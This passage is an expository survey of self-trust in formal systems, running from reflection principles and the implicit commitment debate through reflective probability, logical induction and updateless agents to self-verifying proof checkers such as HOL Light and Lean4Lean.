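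Turing showed that for each true statement of the form "every number has property F", where a calculation can check F for each number, some description of ω + 1 leads to a theory that proves it. According to *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024), Turing conjectured that repeated reflection could reach every truth of arithmetic, and in 1962 Feferman refuted this for the ordinary reflection principle but proved it for uniform reflection.

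If Goldbach's conjecture is true, some series of reflection steps starting from PA ends in a theory that proves it. This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, because no single description works for every truth. If one did, it would give a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms that proved every truth of arithmetic, which is impossible.

### What the choice of path already contains

The standard objection is that the description of the ordinal already contains the information that reflection seems to produce. In a simplified example, a program lists PA's axioms while searching for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it adds 0 = 1 to the list.

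If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program lists exactly PA's axioms. If we add to PA the statement that no contradiction follows from the axioms on this list, the resulting theory proves Goldbach's conjecture, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. The added statement expresses more than trust in PA, because we can't know that the list contains only PA's axioms unless we already know that the conjecture is true. Turing's and Feferman's original proofs both use definitions of this kind, and Feferman's combines them in very complicated ways.

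Pakhomov and colleagues give a simpler proof of Feferman's theorem. It uses well-orders, which are orderings with no infinite descending sequence.

1. For any sentence P of arithmetic, construct a computable ordering that is a well-order exactly when P is true.
2. Show that PA plus induction along this ordering proves P.
3. Show that repeating uniform reflection along the ordering, with one more step at the end, proves induction along it.

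The last two steps work even if P is false. In that case, the construction still gives a theory that proves P, but the ordering has an infinite descent, so it does not describe an ordinal. To know that the path is legitimate, we have to know that P is true.

The ordinals in the theorem are also surprisingly small. Pakhomov and colleagues show that ω + 1 is enough for any true sentence that starts with "for every" and has three alternating groups of quantifiers, and that ω² + 1 is enough for five groups. All the ordinals this method needs are far below ε₀, so the length of the path does not explain how the method reaches such difficult truths.

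Feferman also found infinite paths that each yield every truth of arithmetic. But as *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains, no such path has a definition of the form "there is a set of numbers such that…", followed by a statement of arithmetic about that set. Feferman stressed that his results have limited value for gaining knowledge.

The objection does not apply to the first few steps, where it is clear which theory each axiom is about. It is also weaker for ordinals with natural descriptions, where the number of reflection steps needed to reach a theory does indicate how strong that theory is.

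### What Gentzen's proof assumes

Gentzen's 1936 consistency proof relies on a principle about a natural description of ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

1. Assign an ordinal below ε₀ to every derivation in PA.
2. Give a procedure that would turn any derivation of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal.
3. Conclude that no such derivation exists, because repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀.

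The first two steps need only primitive recursive arithmetic, a weak theory for calculating with finite objects. The third needs induction up to ε₀, though only for properties that a calculation can check. PA proves induction up to each of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on, but not up to ε₀.

Gentzen's theory proves the consistency of PA but does not include all of PA, since it lacks PA's induction for complicated formulas. Someone who doubts those induction axioms but finds it evident that every descent through the ordinals ends can therefore learn something from the proof. Kleene wrote in 1952 that whether the proof secures arithmetic in Hilbert's sense was a matter for individual judgement.

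Someone who already accepts PA can reach the same principle by reflection. PA proves that, for every *n*, it can prove induction up to a tower of *n* ωs. Uniform reflection then gives induction up to all of these towers, and hence up to ε₀. Nicolai and Piazza explain that adding uniform reflection to PA gives exactly the same theorems as adding induction up to ε₀ for every formula. Gentzen's principle and trust in PA are therefore closely related, although people may have different reasons for accepting them.

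### Bound to trust, or only entitled?

Philosophers call Feferman's idea the implicit commitment thesis. The usual form of the thesis is that accepting a theory commits one to further statements that the theory cannot prove. The main dispute is over what "commits" means.

In 2015 the philosopher Walter Dean argued that a person can have a coherent reason to accept a theory and nothing beyond it. One of his examples is finitism, the view that only reasoning about finite objects is secure. William Tait identified this reasoning with primitive recursive arithmetic. Another example is Daniel Isaacson's view that Peano arithmetic captures exactly the truths we can perceive by grasping the structure of the natural numbers.

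Reflection would force the finitist to accept much more, namely all of PA's induction axioms. Suppose φ holds for 0, and holds for *x* + 1 whenever it holds for *x*. For each number *m*, φ(*m*) follows from these assumptions by pure logic in about *m* steps. A weak arithmetic can prove that such a derivation exists for every *m*. Uniform reflection then gives φ(*m*) for every *m*, which is induction for φ. The same argument works for every formula.

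Nicolai and Piazza show that the problem is even worse for Edward Nelson, who doubted that 2ⁿ exists for every number *n*. In a theory without that assumption, adding uniform reflection just for pure logic yields PA.

Nicolai and Piazza propose that accepting a theory always commits one to a "semantic core", which includes the statement that its axioms are true. Any further commitment depends on one's reasons for accepting the theory. To state the core, they add a truth predicate but do not allow it in induction axioms. This blocks the usual argument that all theorems are true, which uses induction on the length of proofs. A finitist can then call the axioms true without having to accept any new arithmetic. But the semantic core alone does not give an agent the general assurance about its theorems that Feferman wanted.

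Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, set out an argument for the stronger conclusion. It uses two principles:

- Invariance: if a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, and a weak theory can verify this, then the second theory carries all the commitments of the first.
- Generalisation (their name for it is "reflection"): if a weak theory proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all axioms of a theory, then accepting that theory commits one to "φ(x) for every x".

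Neither principle has to add anything to PA on its own, but together they yield uniform reflection. PA already proves each sentence of the form "if *t* codes a proof of φ(*n*), then φ(*n*)". We can add all these sentences as axioms without gaining any theorems, so by invariance our commitments stay the same. Generalisation then commits us to the statement that covers every *t* and *n*, which is uniform reflection. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the two principles, and Dean's finitist has a reason to reject generalisation, because it turns separate cases into one general claim.

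Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, defends a weaker view. A person who accepts PA is not rationally bound to believe that PA is consistent, but can come to know it without a proof. The process has three stages:

1. The person notices that they are disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. They realise that a contradiction would undermine their acceptance of PA. They can respond by accepting PA less firmly, or by believing that it is consistent.
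3. They work out that Con(PA), built from the standard provability predicate, expresses this belief in arithmetic.

The important step is the second stage, where the person forms the belief without giving any independent justification for it. Horsten adapts Crispin Wright's idea that we may rely on a presupposition if we have no reason to doubt it and any attempt to justify it would rest on presuppositions that are no more secure. Wright thinks this permits us only to trust the presupposition, but Horsten thinks we may also believe it.

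The permission depends on having good reasons for the original theory. Horsten considers someone who believes a guru's teachings only because they assume the guru is holy. If they noticed this reliance, they might come to believe that the guru is reliable, but they would not be entitled to that belief. Reflection can therefore extend justified trust, but people cannot use it to find out whether their trust was justified to begin with.

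Horsten makes this case only for consistency, and leaves open whether a similar process leads to full reflection. Cezary Cieśliński's 2017 account of that stronger step adds a predicate for what it is rational to believe, with the principle that whatever the enlarged theory proves is believable. For suitable starting theories, one can then prove that "everything this theory proves is true" is believable. A person may then accept the statement itself, unless there are overriding reasons against it. Like Weaver's rule about assertible sentences, this permits a step that the theory doesn't prove to be safe.

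Other philosophers still disagree about whether there is any implicit commitment at all. Brauer (2022), in *In defense of the implicit commitment thesis*, argues from the notion of mathematical certainty that there is one, and holds that his version of the thesis avoids the difficulties Dean raised. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds a range of arguments for the thesis inadequate. Heck suggests that a soundness proof should explain why a reflection principle is true, whether or not the proof gives us a reason to believe the principle.

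Horsten's position seems easier to defend than Feferman's, because it allows people to trust PA without calling the finitist irrational. But showing that a person may adopt a belief does not explain how to build an agent that can act on one.

### An agent that believes in its own logic

The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that every reasoning agent relies on an unproved belief that its logic is sound. The belief concerns how the logic's symbols relate to the world, so the logic alone cannot establish it. For example, a chess program that lacks the rule for castling can follow its rules perfectly and still draw false conclusions about a game.

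If an agent A trusts the proofs it finds in a logic L, it has the same reason to trust a proof in L that another agent finds. On this view, the Löbian obstacle disappears because A no longer needs to prove that L is sound. If a proof leads to a false prediction, A can revise its logic, its interpretation of the symbols or its confidence in proofs in L.

In the comments, the researcher Abram Demski asked how this belief would change what the agent does. If the belief doesn't affect the agent's reasoning or decisions, the agent is the same as before and the obstacle remains. If the agent reasons with the belief that L is sound, it now uses a stronger system, L′, and can trust agents that use only L but not agents that share its belief in L. If the belief is instead that L and this very belief are sound together, the system is inconsistent when L includes enough arithmetic.

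The post's author replied that A only has to trust B's proofs in L, whatever else B believes. This is enough if B hands its proofs to A, or if B acts only on proofs in L. But such a B cannot approve a copy of itself without acting on the belief that A used, and A's belief in L doesn't cover an agent that does so. The proposal therefore explains why an agent may rely on proofs it has not checked, but doesn't provide a design for an endless chain of successors.

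### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

In the 1980s the logician Raymond Smullyan studied the same problem by replacing "the theory proves P" with "the reasoner believes P". His reasoners believe what follows from their beliefs. When they believe something, they also believe that they believe it (positive introspection). If they can form sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P", Löb's theorem applies to them, so they believe "if I believe P, then P" only when they already believe P. Smullyan called such reasoners modest.

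Ahrenbach's *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that this causes trouble for KD45, a standard logic of belief. KD45 includes positive introspection and an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom, so by the argument of Gödel's second theorem it also believes 0 = 1, which contradicts the axiom.

Ahrenbach solves the problem by dropping positive introspection. In his first logic, an agent believes P only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows P. His second logic requires only that the agent's knowledge leave that possibility open. Requiring the agent to believe that it knows P would bring positive introspection back, because knowing P includes believing it.

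The change lets the agent believe that its beliefs are consistent. Feferman's unusual description of PA's axioms has the same effect because it violates D3, which corresponds to positive introspection. The drawback is that an agent might believe the dam is safe without believing that it believes this.

Even without positive introspection, the agent cannot consistently believe "if I believe P, then P" for every P. Benacerraf's contradiction still follows, with "I do not believe this sentence" in place of "I cannot prove this sentence".

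The same argument creates a problem for the knowledge part of Ahrenbach's logics. He keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. The agent knows every theorem of the logic, so it knows "if I know P, then P" for every P. If the language also has a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", the contradiction returns. Ahrenbach wants to allow such sentences, but his proof that the logics are sound uses structures in which this one cannot exist. The contradiction can be avoided if everything the agent knows is true but the agent does not know this in general, as with Alexander's machine that knows its own code.

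## The view that probabilities can carry the self-trust that proofs cannot

The reasoners that Smullyan and Ahrenbach studied either believe a sentence or don't, and "I do not believe this sentence" leaves them with no good answer. A reasoner with degrees of belief has more possible answers, and in 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that it can know its own probabilities almost exactly without contradicting itself. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) states that a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function. Yudkowsky hoped this would lead to a way around the Löbian obstacle, though nobody had yet shown how a self-modifying agent would use the result.

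### Almost exact knowledge of one's own probabilities

P(φ) is the probability that the reasoner gives to the sentence φ. These probabilities have to be coherent, which means that logical truths get 1, contradictions get 0, and P(φ) is always the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). The reasoner's language also has a symbol for P, so the reasoner can have beliefs about its own probabilities.

The reasoner cannot be certain of every fact about where its probabilities lie, because the diagonal lemma gives a sentence H that is equivalent to "P(H) is below 1/2".

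- If P(H) is below 1/2, the reasoner is certain that it is. It is then certain of H, so P(H) is 1.
- If P(H) is 1/2 or more, the reasoner is certain of that instead. It is then certain that H is false, so P(H) is 0.

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász asked for slightly less. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b, they required:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The contradiction now disappears if P(H) is exactly 1/2. The reasoner is certain that P(H) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and also between 0.4999 and 0.5001. But every such interval includes values on both sides of 1/2, so the reasoner can remain unsure whether P(H) is below 1/2. It gives that claim a probability of 1/2, the same probability it gives H.

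It takes a further argument to show that one assignment of probabilities can satisfy the principle for all sentences at once:

1. Start with any coherent assignment P that is certain of the theory's axioms. List every true statement of the form "P(φ) lies between a and b".
2. Find the coherent assignments that are certain of the axioms and of everything on this list. These assignments are right about P, but they may be wrong about themselves.
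3. Use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that some assignment is among those that are right about it. This assignment is right about itself.

Kakutani's theorem applies only if the assignments in the second step don't change abruptly when P changes slightly. The strict inequalities ensure this, because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does any probability close enough to it. The proof shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to compute it.

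Such a reasoner has odd beliefs about numbers. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "P(K) is below 1". If P(K) were below 1, the reasoner would be certain of this and therefore of K. So P(K) is 1. Since the reasoner is certain of K, it is certain that P(K) is below 1. By the principle, it is also certain that P(K) is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on, but no ordinary number is below 1 and above all of these.

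*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* concludes that any reasoner of this kind gives probability zero to the standard natural numbers. Such a reasoner is certain that non-standard numbers exist, much as the endless chains of theories in the Procrastination Theorem have only non-standard models. The argument assumes that a reasoner who is certain of each statement in an infinite series is certain of all of them together. Without this assumption, some probability assignments satisfy a version of the principle and fit the standard numbers.

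The reasoner also cannot be certain that it satisfies the principle in general. If it were, it could argue that if P(K) is below 1, then by the principle it is certain of that, so it is certain of K, and P(K) is 1. Like Alexander's machine that knows its own code, the reasoner has a good property that it cannot know it has.

Another approach is to leave sentences like H without a truth value. The 2013 draft objects that such a language has no way to test which sentences lack a value, and no limit on how many do. The philosopher Catrin Campbell-Moore nevertheless developed this approach for probabilities in *How to express self-referential probability*. She argues that principles about a reasoner's knowledge of its own probabilities should use a truth predicate, so that they apply to true statements about probability.

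### Oracles that may answer at random

If a program asks for a prediction of its own output and then does the opposite, any definite prediction will be wrong. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem by letting the predictor answer at random in some cases. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does program M output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it may answer at random if the two are equal.

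Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, M would never output 1, and if it always answered no, M would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out, the oracle has to answer by tossing a fair coin. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so either answer is allowed.

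An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions in a world that contains the agent itself. Suppose utilities range from 0 to 1. The agent considers a program E that simulates the world with each action and outputs 1 with probability

(utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1) / 2

If action 1 has expected utility 0.8 and action 0 has 0.6, this probability is 0.6. The agent asks the oracle whether the probability is greater than 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The simulated world may include other agents that use the oracle in the same way, perhaps to predict this agent.

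In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players were ordinary programs and each tried to predict the other by running it, neither would finish. With a reflective oracle, both choose heads half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents using such an oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

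No program can compute a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that a program can output guesses about one such oracle that eventually settle on the right values, but the program cannot detect when they have settled. The existence proof again relies on Kakutani's theorem, and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) simplifies it.

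Reflective oracles also help with a problem in the theory of prediction. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers a huge class of hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Its predictions are harder to compute than those of the hypotheses it is meant to cover, and giving both the predictor and the hypotheses an ordinary oracle only moves the problem up a level. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a version in which the best predictor is one of the hypotheses.

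Suppose every second bit in a sequence repeats the one before it, but the other bits follow no computable rule. One hypothesis in Kusum's class uses the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. The predictor's total loss can exceed this hypothesis's by only a fixed amount, so the predictor has to learn the rule. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn it.

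The oracle's answers are correct by definition, so this theory describes agents whose predictions about themselves are already reliable. It doesn't explain how a program with limited time could make such predictions.

### A market in unproved sentences

A program cannot have coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic from the start. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, consider probabilities that give 1 to every truth of arithmetic. No formula of arithmetic can define them, since "has probability 1" would then define truth, which Tarski's theorem forbids. If the probabilities only have to give 1 to every provable sentence, a formula can define them, but Mercier and colleagues find that they are still not computable.

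Coherence also rules out doubt about calculations. If the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner who is certain of the axioms must be certain of the digit, even if nobody has calculated it.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016, lets a program start with poor probabilities and improve them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a market. Each day the program sets prices for sentences, while a separate program lists the theorems of a theory such as PA one by one. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 0.7.

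Traders are strategies for buying and selling shares at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Winnings and losses are possible if they are compatible with what the theorem-lister has proved so far. The program is a logical inductor if the market can't be exploited by any trader that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably fast. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every such list of theorems.

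This requirement has many consequences, because a trader could profit forever from any pattern that it can find quickly but the prices never reflect. For example, if a fast program produces a theorem φₙ for each day n, the price of φₙ on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs take far longer than n days to appear. Levine suggests that an agent that faces an unfamiliar program, and hasn't yet found a proof that the program will cooperate, could use such prices as its degree of confidence that it will.

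Logical inductors also learn to trust their theory in a limited way. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows, and let Cₙ be the statement that no proof in PA of up to f(n) symbols ends in 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, the probability a logical inductor assigns to Cₙ on day n approaches 1. But Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the probability of any sentence PA cannot prove has a limit below 1. This applies to Con(PA), which covers proofs of every length, though its limit may be close to 1.

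It also learns about its own prices. Suppose that on each day n the price of φₙ lies between a and b, and is not too close to either. The price of the sentence "today's price of φₙ is between a and b" approaches $1 as n grows. If the price of φₙ is instead clearly outside the interval, the price of that sentence approaches $0. This resembles the 2013 principle, but holds for a program that can actually run.

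The version of H for day n is "the price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents". If its price were often well below 50 cents, a trader could buy shares on those days, knowing that each would be worth $1. If the price were often well above 50 cents, a trader could sell shares that would be worthless. The price therefore has to approach 50 cents.

### What it means to trust later prices

A logical inductor expects its later prices to equal its current ones on average. This isn't enough for trust, because someone who gives a sentence a probability of 1/2, and expects to reject it if it is true and accept it if it is false, also expects their later probability to average 1/2.

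A better test of trust is whether the inductor would give φ a probability of at least p if it learned that the later price of φ will be above p. It cannot pass this test for every sentence. Let L be the sentence "the later price of L is below 80 cents". If the inductor learned that the later price of L will be above 80 cents, it should conclude that L is false, but the test requires it to give L a probability of at least 0.8.

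Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replaced the sharp threshold with a gradual one. Let S be 0 if the later price is p or less, and 1 if it is at least p + δ, with S rising in a straight line in between. If p is 0.8 and δ is 0.01, a later price of 0.805 gives S a value of 1/2. The self-trust theorem is:

Eₙ[φₙ × S] ≳ pₙ × Eₙ[S]

Here φₙ counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and Eₙ is the inductor's expectation on day n. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero as n grows. The sentences φₙ, the thresholds pₙ and the widths δₙ can be any sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, provided each δₙ is positive. The later day is f(n), where f(n) > n and a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n).

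If S has a reasonable chance of being above zero, we can divide both sides by Eₙ[S]. The theorem then means roughly that, given a later price above pₙ, the inductor now gives φₙ a probability of at least pₙ. For L, the left side before dividing is 0 because L is false whenever S is above zero. The right side is also close to 0, because the later price will be very close to 80 cents, and S is close to 0 even if the price is slightly above that.

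This kind of self-trust avoids Löb's theorem because the inductor treats its later confidence in φ as good evidence for φ, without being certain that if it will be confident of φ, then φ is true.

The guarantees hold only in the limit and only to limited precision. A program could set absurd prices for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor, because changing finitely many days doesn't affect a limit. In the reservoir example, agent A therefore couldn't use the theorem to decide whether to rely on B's judgement tomorrow. The theorem also covers only a program's trust in its own later prices, whereas B might use a different program. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor, that the method uses resources inefficiently, and that it does not make decisions.

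### Agents that have no wish to change themselves

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of decisions. One agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two can be the same agent at different times. Whether one trusts the other depends on which modifications are available. An agent can trust its successor in this sense and still be mistaken, because the definition concerns only what the agent expects.

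Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you've seen heads, you can only lose by paying, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $45 on average. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy it would have chosen before the toss, so it doesn't need to modify itself to stick to that policy.

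In one version of the theory, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with an action for every situation it might face. Demski and colleagues prove in a few lines that it never strictly prefers to modify itself:

1. Take any policy that includes a self-modification, such as rewiring a circuit.
2. Replace the modification with a pretence that looks the same from outside, and have the agent then act as the modified version would have acted.
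3. Assume that the world rewards only outward behavior. The two policies are then equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer the modification.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles every action in advance. The Vingean principle requires an agent to trust later decisions that it cannot predict, and this agent never has to do so.

In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time and is unsure what it will do in other situations, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks it is more than two-thirds likely to press red the other time, pressing red has the higher expected payoff. Such an agent might want to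 modify itself so that it chooses both actions together.

To rule this out, Demski and colleagues assume that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. From this they prove that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but they complain that the assumption "plays too large a role". The agent's self-trust comes from the assumption that it thinks its own decisions are good, rather than from how it makes them.

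Their third theorem comes closer to explaining the trust. The agent knows its decision procedure but not which actions the procedure will select. It reasons that a later decision will already be the best one, so forcing that decision in advance would gain nothing. The theorem allows each self-modification to change only one other decision, and it still needs an assumption about coordination, though a weaker one. It also assumes that the agent estimates the value of its future choice to be at least as high as it would if it had already found the best action. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

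The third theorem also relies on the agent having expectations about its own expectations, without establishing how it can have these without contradiction. Demski and colleagues suggest using the 2013 framework, but note that it isn't computationally feasible. Logical induction is computable, but it doesn't fit updateless agents well, because they judge actions by their earliest beliefs and a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues sketch extra conditions that might solve this and conjecture that a better tiling theorem would follow.

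### Arguments that exist but that nobody has seen

Unlike a proof checker, a heuristic estimator would accept arguments that fall short of proof. It would take a mathematical quantity and some arguments about it, and return a best guess. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) use the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, a reasonable guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If an argument shows that the first digit is 5, the guess rises to 90.5. Given all 20 digits, the estimator returns the exact sum, 78. Nobody has built a general estimator of this kind.

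In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu suggest that such an estimator might be able to trust itself. Suppose it is given an argument that there exists another argument that would lead it to a high estimate of X. It could then raise its estimate of X without seeing the second argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply, because the estimator can take the existence of the second argument as evidence without giving a high probability to the sentence "if a persuasive argument for X exists, then X".

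They apply this to ZFC, which is ZF with the axiom of choice. By default, an estimator might expect ZFC to be inconsistent, because any of infinitely many possible proofs could end in a contradiction. But ZFC can prove that, for every finite set of its axioms, it has a proof that those axioms are consistent. If the existence of a proof is persuasive, the estimator can conclude that every finite set is almost surely consistent, and so that ZFC is too.

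This reasoning goes from "every case is provable" to "every case is true". Artemov's selector proofs cannot justify that step, but here the conclusion is only an estimate. The same reasoning would apply to Solovay's theory, which refutes its own consistency, so an estimator that accepted that theory's axioms would have to let the refutation override the argument. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call their discussion speculation and say that nobody can properly assess it without a clearer idea of how an estimator would work.

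Arguments can also mislead even when each one is correct. If someone shows the estimator only the positive terms of a long sum, its estimate will be too high. A persuasive argument is therefore weaker evidence than a proof, and letting two sides take turns presenting arguments doesn't always correct the estimate.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues later proposed that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In one version of this requirement, which resembles a property of logical inductors, the estimator's current estimate should equal its prediction of the estimate it would give after receiving more arguments. But an estimator could satisfy this by treating questions about its own output as a special case, without making its estimates any more accurate. They therefore also considered requiring the errors to average out over a range of problems. For one simple estimation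 problem, they showed that computing a linear estimator that meets a requirement of this kind is #P-hard, so there is probably no fast method.

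## Is a self-check worth anything? The record of proof checkers that verify themselves

A theory's proof of its own consistency seems worthless, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, a proof of Con(PA) in PA would even show that PA is inconsistent. Willard's theories can prove their own consistency and still be consistent, but an inconsistent theory with the same axiom would prove its own consistency too.

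Hilbert planned to prove strong theories consistent using only weaker ones. This would have avoided this objection, because someone who doubted the strong theory could still trust the proof. But Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof whenever the strong theory includes the weak one.

Artemov answers that the evidence for consistency comes from a meaningful argument, and that formalizing that argument only certifies what the argument assumed. For example, an attempt to formalize Gentzen's proof in PA fails at induction up to ε₀, which shows that the proof needs something beyond PA. Artemov's own proof, which treats each derivation separately, can be formalized in PA.

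Artemov correctly adds that the meaningful argument fails if the theory is inconsistent, but the person making it may not notice. Gottlob Frege believed the axioms of his system of logic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902. Before then, Frege would have accepted an argument that his axioms were true and his rules preserved truth. A formal self-proof can make such assumptions explicit but can't justify them.

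### The kernel of a proof checker

A proof checker can make errors even if its logic is consistent, because the program may not implement that logic correctly. A self-check could find such errors.

HOL Light is a checker for higher-order logic (HOL), in which "for every" can range over functions and sets as well as numbers. Its kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects each proof step, has only about 400 lines of code. As Harrison explains in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem". The rest of the program can search for proofs by any method, but the kernel has to check every step. A mistake in the search code can stop HOL Light from finding a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem.

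A mistake in the kernel can let the checker prove a false statement, which programmers call a soundness bug. Earlier versions of HOL had two kinds. Some were errors in the logic, such as a rule that let the definition of a new symbol depend on a type that the symbol itself did not mention. Suppose c is defined to mean "any two things of type α are equal". Then c is true if α has one member, but false if α is the type of truth values, which has two. Since c doesn't mention α, both results apply to the same c, making it both true and false.

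Other bugs were errors in the program, usually in how it renamed variables. For example, a function might ignore its input x, a truth value, and return a different variable that is also called x but has the unspecified type α. If we replace α with the type of truth values, the two variables become the same, and the function returns its input. The kernel has to rename one of them to prevent this.

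### HOL Light verified in HOL Light

HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison used HOL Light to prove two similar results:

- HOL with an extra axiom about large sets proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

Both proofs interpret each type as a set and show that the rules lead only from truths to truths. Without the axiom of infinity, the basic type of individuals can have a single member, so every type built from it is finite. Any infinite set can hold all of these types, and HOL can prove that infinite sets exist. With the axiom of infinity, the interpretation needs the set of natural numbers, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to hold them all, so Harrison's extra axiom supplies one. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists.

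The second result is about a logic without the axiom of infinity, which is weaker than the one people use, but Harrison argues that it addresses most practical worries. Almost all the known bugs in HOL provers' code involved renaming variables, and they led to contradictions with or without that axiom. A proof about the weaker logic therefore checks the code most likely to be wrong.

To connect the proofs to the program, Harrison translated the kernel's functions into definitions in HOL. He left out the rules for defining new constants and types, and he did not model every feature of OCaml, the kernel's programming language. His model omitted a known weakness: OCaml let programs alter text after creating it, so code outside the kernel could change the names inside a formula.

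A soundness bug in HOL Light might also have allowed a false proof that HOL Light has no soundness bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that a bug nobody had seen would first appear in this proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a prover that has a similar logic but a very different design, and so is unlikely to have the same bug.

In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the rules for definitions. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, and proved that the kernel follows the rules they had shown to be sound. The proof therefore covers the actual program instead of a hand translation. This work led to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. The soundness proof assumes that a universe of sets satisfying the usual axioms of set theory exists, which HOL cannot prove.

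### Rocq and Lean

Rocq, formerly called Coq, treats statements as types and proofs as programs, so its kernel is a type checker. To check a proof, the kernel often has to compute two expressions and see whether they give the same result. This works reliably only if every such computation ends, a property called normalisation.

Normalisation also implies consistency, because a proof of a contradiction, once fully computed, would need a form that no such proof can have. So if Rocq is consistent, it cannot prove its own normalisation. The MetaRocq project, which verifies a Rocq type checker in Rocq, takes normalisation as an axiom and proves from it that the checker accepts all correct proofs and no others.

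Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, notes that MetaRocq also assumed the correctness of the guard checker, which checks that recursive definitions terminate. Guard checkers had been a source of soundness bugs, so this assumption covered a part of the program where errors were likely.

Lean4Lean is Carneiro's type checker for Lean, written in Lean. It closely follows Lean's official C++ kernel and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. In one test this took 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official kernel.

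Carneiro couldn't assume normalisation for Lean, because Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand had found an expression whose computation never ends. Lean4Lean instead counts nested calls and reports an error after 1,000, which is enough to check all of Mathlib. This limit can make the checker reject a correct proof but not accept a wrong one.

Formalising Lean's rules exposed a mistake in Carneiro's 2019 proof that every Lean expression has essentially one type. The proof sorted typing arguments into levels. It needed the combination of an argument at level i with one at level j to be no higher than the larger of the two, but the result can be as high as i + j. Carneiro now lists the theorem as a conjecture. His proof that Lean is consistent, given certain assumptions about large sets, can use a different argument that doesn't depend on it.

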